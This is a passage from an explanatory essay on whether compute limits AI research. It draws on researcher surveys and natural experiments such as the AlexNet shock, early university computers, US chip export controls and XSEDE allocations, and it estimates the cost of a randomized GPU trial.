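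In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita suggested that academics with little compute had settled into subfields and projects that didn't need much. One survey respondent deliberately chose such projects and saw "several lifetimes worth" of them. Such self-selection is compatible with either explanation of compute growth. Researchers may enter compute-heavy fields because experiments there produce better results, or because they value scale for its own sake.

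Researchers may also need more compute because they have used more of it. A group that gains access to a cluster may hire students who know how to run large experiments, then plan its next project around them. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had outgrown their access over the previous two years. Their needs may have grown because they had become used to larger experiments or because their research questions had changed.

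CSET surveyed each person only once, so its data can't show whether the desire for compute came before or after heavy use. Only 332 people reported their GPU-hours, and CSET had to combine the highest categories because so few people were in them. A better test would follow applicants to a cluster that awards time by lottery.

| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Returns are higher in heavy users' fields | Winners' results improve, especially in compute-heavy fields |
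| These fields attract people who value scale | New doctoral students who already want large experiments choose these fields, even where extra compute improves results little |
| Use creates its own demand | A year later, winners want more compute than losers do, even if their results have not improved |

Reviewers who don't know how much compute each group used would have to judge the results, because papers may be cited more just for using more compute. In related work, Boudou and McKeon found that researchers who received more computing relative to their needs published many more papers and moved into newer, less popular topics. That is evidence for higher returns to compute, but it doesn't show whether the extra computing also increased how much those researchers wanted next.

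Gelles and colleagues warn that heavy users would be the most motivated to seek out new public compute, so providing it broadly could widen existing gaps. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the US, made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. On average, an R1 user used only about a fifth more time than other users did, so these figures show little gap among users. They also exclude researchers who never applied.

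### Academic hardware in 2024

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a later survey, from April 2024, in which 50 academics at 35 institutions described the hardware they could use. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at 3 out of 5 or lower, where 3 meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines.

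Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that most academics would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. Their sample was small and recruited through social media and word of mouth, but the conclusion is plausible and doesn't conflict with the CSET survey, in which few people put compute first. When a university has already bought the machines, running another experiment mostly means waiting, so many experiments are worth running. CSET's budget question, by contrast, asked people to choose between compute and other things they wanted.

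Khandelwal and colleagues also tested how quickly academic hardware can train models. The original training of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, took three days on 64 GPUs. They estimated that four A100s would need 41 days with standard software settings. They then tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques for each setup and found one that reduced the time to 18 days, which is within reach of the better-equipped respondents.

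The 18-day figure looks optimistic. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps on random data and extrapolated to the full run. Their own figures for the model's compute and the chips' top speed imply that the chips would have to run at nearly full speed throughout:

1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP / (4 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 18 × 86,400 seconds) = 0.99

Large runs typically achieve 30–50%. At 50%, this one would take about five weeks. The comparison between 41 and 18 days is probably more reliable, since an error in the method would affect both numbers. If so, better settings shortened the run as much as more than doubling the number of GPUs would have. Some of the apparent shortage of compute may therefore be a shortage of people who know how to use it, which fits the high value CSET's respondents put on talent.

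Even with the best settings, training a model with 6.9 billion parameters would take about a month on eight H100s. Only 10% of the respondents had access to any H100s, and only 17% had trained a model of up to a billion parameters from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field loses useful checks as a result. Researchers at first credited the success of CLIP, an influential image model from 2021, largely to its training objective. Controlled experiments later showed that the objective contributed less than they had thought.

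### Beliefs about scaling

No later survey appears to have repeated CSET's questions. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, published in November 2026, still relies on the 2024 survey of 50 academics. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 authors in late 2024, but asked what hardware they had used rather than what they needed.

The field has changed since 2022. Musser, the CSET report's lead author, argued in a 2023 op-ed that policy should suit AI research as a whole, not just "a few important but anomalous language models". Hao and colleagues found that papers on foundation models, most of them about language, rose from 2% of papers at eight conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. If more researchers now resemble the heavy users of 2022, a new survey would probably find more concern about compute. The increase might be modest, though, because many of these papers study models that companies have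 already trained.

In CSET's survey, 59% of respondents strongly agreed that compute had driven AI's progress over the previous decade, but only 40% expected it to do so over the next. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31% for the previous decade to 53% for the next. The reasoning techniques introduced in late 2024 fit that forecast, although OpenAI later returned to larger training runs as well.

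The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 researchers for a report on the field's future, published in March 2025. According to The Decoder, 67% of the respondents were academics. TechSpot reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that broadly matches human abilities. TechSpot presents this result alongside claims that returns to AI investment are diminishing, but the question was about a much more distant goal. A researcher could expect scaling to fall short of general intelligence and still expect the next larger model to be worth its cost.

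Researchers also misjudge what their colleagues think. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 327 active authors in language processing in May and June 2022, asking for their own views and their guesses at everyone else's. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field, but on average they guessed that 47% did. They guessed that 58% would say the field focused too much on scale, but 71% did. The sample overrepresented researchers in the US and probably those on Twitter.

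This mistaken belief could sustain the publication norms that the budget explanation relies on. An author who wrongly thinks most reviewers are enthusiastic about scale has a reason to run a bigger experiment than the research question needs. Michael and colleagues did not ask whether anyone had run a bigger experiment for this reason.

### Requests from reviewers

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) provides the best survey evidence on reviewers, with 312 responses from language-processing researchers in July 2021. Of the respondents, 30.1% said a reviewer had asked them in the previous three years for experiments that were too expensive for them, 52.6% said this had not happened, and the rest were unsure. The invitation, ACL's *Efficient NLP Survey*, opened with the growing use of computation and its environmental effects,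 which may have attracted people who were already concerned.

The requests were concentrated among certain authors. If they had arrived at random, the standard formula for rare events would predict:

Average requests per person: −ln(1 − 0.301) = 0.36  
Share with two or more requests: 1 − 0.699 × (1 + 0.36) = 0.05

77 people, or about 25%, had received more than one. Some of them probably submitted more papers and so received more reviews. Others may have worked on topics where reviewers routinely expect large experiments. The pressure is therefore uneven, and an average across the field would understate it for the authors it affects most.

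Of those who answered a follow-up question, 65.9% thought the criticism was unjustified, meaning that their smaller experiments had already supported their main claims. If they were right, these reviewers were asking for more scale than the research needed, as the norms argument predicts. However, authors are poor judges of reviews of their own papers, and Lee and colleagues had no one else assess the requests. A CSET respondent similarly complained that reviewers often reject papers for limited experiments when the authors lacked compute.

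A third of respondents to Lee and colleagues' survey thought the community would often or always have valued their work more if they'd had more compute, and another third thought it sometimes would have. Researchers at large companies, who had the most GPUs, thought so slightly less often. The answers don't show whether more compute would have made the papers better or more impressive, and either could help an author get published. To justify a request for more experiments, 83.7% wanted reviewers to explain what evidence the experiments would add, which would help to separate the two.

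## What happens to research when access to compute changes

Surveys can show only what researchers think more compute would do for their work. Publication records can't show the direction of causation. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* links extra GPUs to slightly more citations. The GPUs may have improved the papers, or earlier successes may have won the grants that paid for the GPUs.

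A change imposed from outside, such as a ban on chip sales or the gift of a computer, avoids much of this problem because a group's own recent results can't have caused the change.

Comparing the group before and after is still not enough, because most fields grow anyway. Difference-in-differences subtracts the growth of similar groups whose access stayed the same. Suppose a university gets a cluster and its output rises from 100 papers a year to 130, while output at similar universities rises from 100 to 120:

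With the cluster: 130 − 100 = 30 more papers  
Without it: 120 − 100 = 20 more papers  
Estimated effect: 30 − 20 = 10 papers

This assumes that all the universities would have grown equally without the cluster. If they were already growing at different rates, researchers can use a synthetic control, a weighted average of unaffected groups that matches the affected group's past. For example, if 60% of university B's output plus 40% of university C's closely tracked university A's for the ten years before A got the cluster, the same weighted average in later years estimates what A would have produced without it.

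### The deep learning shock of 2012

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) applied a version of this method to 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. They treated AlexNet's unexpected win in a 2012 image-recognition contest as the shock. Ten of the conferences covered AI, and they built the synthetic control from the other 47, which covered areas such as algorithms and mobile computing.

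| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | no clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

Many of the new papers had authors from both a company and an elite university, so they count for both groups. Across all companies, papers written with universities rose by about 41 per conference, compared with 8 for papers written by companies alone. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the gains of the large technology companies and the top 50 universities fell by about half, and every lower group of universities lost ground.

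Two checks support the timing. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they reran the analysis as if the shock had happened in 2009, or as if it had hit software engineering conferences instead. They may still somewhat overestimate the companies' gain, because researchers who moved into AI may have published less at the conferences used for comparison.

The evidence that compute caused the shift is weaker. Ahmed and Wahed had no data on any group's compute, so they used OpenAI's yearly estimates for the best-known models. They tested whether each group's presence at AI conferences rose with those estimates after 2012. An increase of one standard deviation, about 41,700 petaflop/s-days, was associated with 29 more company papers per conference and only 4 more from the elite universities. The presence of universities ranked below 100 fell.

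A single series for the whole field can't separate compute from anything else that rose in the same years, such as salaries for AI researchers. This series also extrapolates OpenAI's trend to 186,000 petaflop/s-days in 2019, about 50 times the compute of GPT-3, which came out a year later. That value makes up 85% of the 20-year total, so the estimate depends heavily on compute that nobody used.

The wording of abstracts gives some independent support. At one large AI conference, companies and elite universities mentioned GPUs more often, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and the cost of computation. Besiroglu and colleagues later found that academics had similarly moved away from compute-heavy topics. The timing also fits. AlexNet needed only two GPUs, which many universities could afford. The companies' advantage stayed small until about 2014 and grew most after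 2016, when much larger experiments became common.

But companies also had private data and could pay far more for staff, so compute was probably one of several reasons for the shift. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018. Their analysis adjusts for the number of papers at each conference, so it measures who published in AI rather than whether the research improved.

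The 2012 result also differs from a change in access because it made compute more valuable without giving anyone more of it. The returns explanation predicts that groups with plenty of compute would then gain relative to the others. They did, but they would also have gained if reviewers had simply started to reward scale.

### Mainframes and campus supercomputers

The arrival of the first university computers is a cleaner case. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, a 2026 draft by Aldighieri and Malpassi, traces 2,200 computer installations at 184 US universities between 1951 and 1971. The machines cost so much that similar universities got them years apart. New York University acquired a UNIVAC I in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, and the University of Chicago received the same model in 1958 as a gift from the manufacturer. Researchers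 could rarely use another university's computer, so universities still waiting for one are a reasonable comparison group.

A university that installed a computer might also have been expanding all its science. Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore added a third comparison, between subjects at the same university. A general expansion should help every subject, but a computer should help most in the subjects where researchers had been doing the most arithmetic. To identify those subjects, they measured how often each subject's papers mentioned calculation by hand or by mechanical calculator in 1940–1944, before digital computers existed.

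Ten years after computers were installed, the calculation-heavy physical sciences had gained about 15% in papers and 22% in citations per paper relative to other physical sciences. In the social sciences, the gains were 10% and 32%. There was no clear effect in the life and health sciences, where earlier reliance on calculation did not predict well who later used computers.

Aldighieri and Malpassi argue that scientists already knew what they wanted to calculate. Lewis Fry Richardson described numerical weather forecasting in 1922, but it became practical only with digital computers around 1950. Output and citations per paper both rose, which is strong evidence for the returns explanation in these fields. If the machines had only made papers easier to produce, citations per paper would probably have fallen as output grew.

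The size of the gain doesn't carry over to machine learning. ENIAC, completed in 1946, was about 1,000 times faster than the mechanical machines before it, and many scientists went from having no computer to having one. A group that moves from four GPUs to eight already has a working method and gets more of the same hardware. The pattern across subjects is more relevant, with extra compute helping most where there were known problems that needed it. That would explain why the heaviest users in the CSET survey were also the most worried about running short.

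Newer machines seem to help as well. *Powering Innovation* (Wang, Quang Huynh and Tang, 2026) used difference-in-differences and found that access to high-performance computing platforms made universities significantly more efficient at producing research, partly by attracting leading researchers. If those researchers came from other universities, some of the gain was a transfer between institutions. A university that buys a large GPU cluster might benefit in the same way without helping the field much.

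An earlier comparison found no gain in computer science itself. *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2014) covered departments in eight disciplines in 2005–06. It counted a department as having a supercomputer if its university had a machine on the list of the world's 500 fastest at any time between 2000 and 2006. Each department was scored on how close it came to the most papers and doctorates achievable with its number of faculty and its students' test scores. A score of 0.5 means the department could in principle have doubled its output.

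Chemistry departments with a supercomputer averaged 0.63, compared with 0.35 for those without one. In physics, the averages were 0.95 and 0.86. Civil engineering departments also did better with a supercomputer. In computer science, the averages were 0.53 with one and 0.50 without, but after a correction for statistical bias, the departments without a supercomputer did better.

Apon and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish cause. Universities with supercomputers tend to be richer, and even their history departments scored slightly higher. That result could reflect historians' use of supercomputers to analyze digitized texts, the universities' wealth, or chance.

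The computer science result is a poor guide to machine learning today because the data come from six years before AlexNet, when few computer scientists needed a supercomputer. Apon and colleagues also suggest that local machines may have drawn faculty into experimental work. If experimental work takes longer, counting papers would make it look inefficient.

### Chip export controls as a cut in access

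The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The controls look like a test of what happens when frontier developers lose access to compute, because the government did not time them to any Chinese developer's results.

Chinese developers have much less of it. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. A US rule from January 2026 would allow sales of about 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that this would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. The baseline is therefore worth at most:

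890,000/2.5 = 356,000 H200 chips

That figure looks low for all the AI chips in China and may include only those added in 2026. Even so, in 2025 OpenAI alone added the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H200s.

The best Chinese models are still close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The real gap is probably wider, because both figures leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released.

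A lag of a few months can hide a large difference in compute. If training compute at the frontier grows 5x a year and methods improve 3x, effective compute grows 15x. A developer with the latest methods but only a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by:

ln(10)/ln(15) = 0.85 years, or about 10 months

By the same formula, a three-month lag corresponds to a twofold shortfall in compute and a seven-month lag to a fivefold one. These rates are rough, but they mean that a short lag alone doesn't show that compute matters little. The relevant shortfall is in the compute used to train each model. It may be smaller than the shortfall in total compute, because a developer can concentrate its chips on final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai both put a larger share of their spending into final runs than OpenAI did.

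If Chinese developers trained their best models with a tenth of the compute or less, the lag is shorter than this calculation predicts. Perhaps American companies could have managed with much less compute. They use a lot of it to serve customers and to run experiments that fail. A follower can skip many of those failed experiments, but the first developer to find a method may still need them.

Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient. The usual example is DeepSeek's V3, which was trained with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that AI benchmark performance rose after successive phases of the controls, and proposes tests of how developers adapted. But benchmark scores rose almost everywhere in those years, and American developers also found more efficient methods without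 a chip ban, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

Chinese developers may also have learned from work done with other companies' compute, by reading published research and by training their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To the extent that distillation explains the short lag, Chinese models depend indirectly on American compute, and the lag partly measures how quickly results spread.

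The cut in access was also incomplete. Developers could stockpile chips before new rules took effect or rent them in other countries. IAPS points out that American exporters can't confirm who is using a chip once it is in China. Nobody outside these companies knows how much compute they lost, so it is hard to say how well they coped without it.

Chinese developers say that compute limits them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company wrote that its model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had used less training compute, and that it planned to use more. Liang had an interest in getting the ban lifted, but a company gains little by pointing out a weakness in its own product. The missing compute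 would therefore probably have been of some use.

The shortage may also do more harm in areas that rankings of the best models don't measure. A developer could keep one model near the frontier and still lack the chips to sell it widely. IAPS estimates that 100,000 H200s would let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month, which it says Chinese laboratories can't currently do.

Learning from others seems to explain the short lag better than dispensable compute does, because it also explains why Chinese developers have stayed close behind without taking a lasting lead. No group of similar developers was unaffected by the controls, so this can't be tested properly. A Chinese developer that led for a long period with far less compute would be much stronger evidence against the returns explanation.

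### The missing experiment

The closest thing to a fair test comes from XSEDE, a US program that shared supercomputers among scientists. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied 711 projects that received computing time through it between 2015 and 2022. A committee first judged how much computing each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Demand always exceeded supply, so the program cut the awards by a formula. Two projects with the same assessed need could receive different amounts only because one applied when the machines were busier.

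When a project received 10 percentage points more of the computing time it needed, it produced about 15% more papers. Going from 80% to 90% of the required time is a 12.5% increase, so output rose roughly in proportion to compute. Average citations and journal quality did not clearly change, and each project's least-cited paper received fewer citations. The extra time therefore seems to have increased the number of papers but not their quality. If machine learning groups respond the same way, studies that compare citations per paper miss the main benefit of compute.

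Machine learning projects may not respond to changes in compute the same way as those in the XSEDE study, where materials research and biophysics were the most common fields. The sample included only projects that had published at least one paper, so the study can't show whether a cut made others fail entirely. Because XSEDE awarded computer time rather than money, the study shows that compute was useful, but not that it was the best use of the funds.

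No published study appears to have assigned GPUs to machine learning groups at random and followed the results. Boudou and McKeon describe the ideal experiment, in which each project gets a random amount of computing up to what it needs. To separate the explanations of compute growth, some groups should receive cash of equal value instead, so that they could choose staff or data over compute. The researchers would also have to count projects that produced nothing and have reviewers judge the work without knowing what each group had received.

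A trial of this kind would need to be large if the effect on each paper is small. Suppose half the groups keep the typical four GPUs and the other half get 40, and the true effect is the 3.5 percentile points found in conference papers. Citation percentiles have a standard deviation of about 29. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, with one paper per group, each half needs:

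2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 29²/3.5² = about 1,080 groups

Lending 36 extra H100s to each of 1,080 groups for three months would cost roughly $210 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour. That is far more than most research grants, but about 0.4% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. A trial that used the number of papers as its outcome could be much smaller if the effect were as large as in XSEDE.

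A cheaper option is to compare applicants to clusters that already rank applications and award computing time until it runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly equal in quality, so later differences in their work would mostly reflect access to compute. Neither design would cover the frontier companies, whose largest runs are too few and too expensive to assign by lottery. OpenAI or Anthropic could still randomly assign a small share of its research chips to internal teams.
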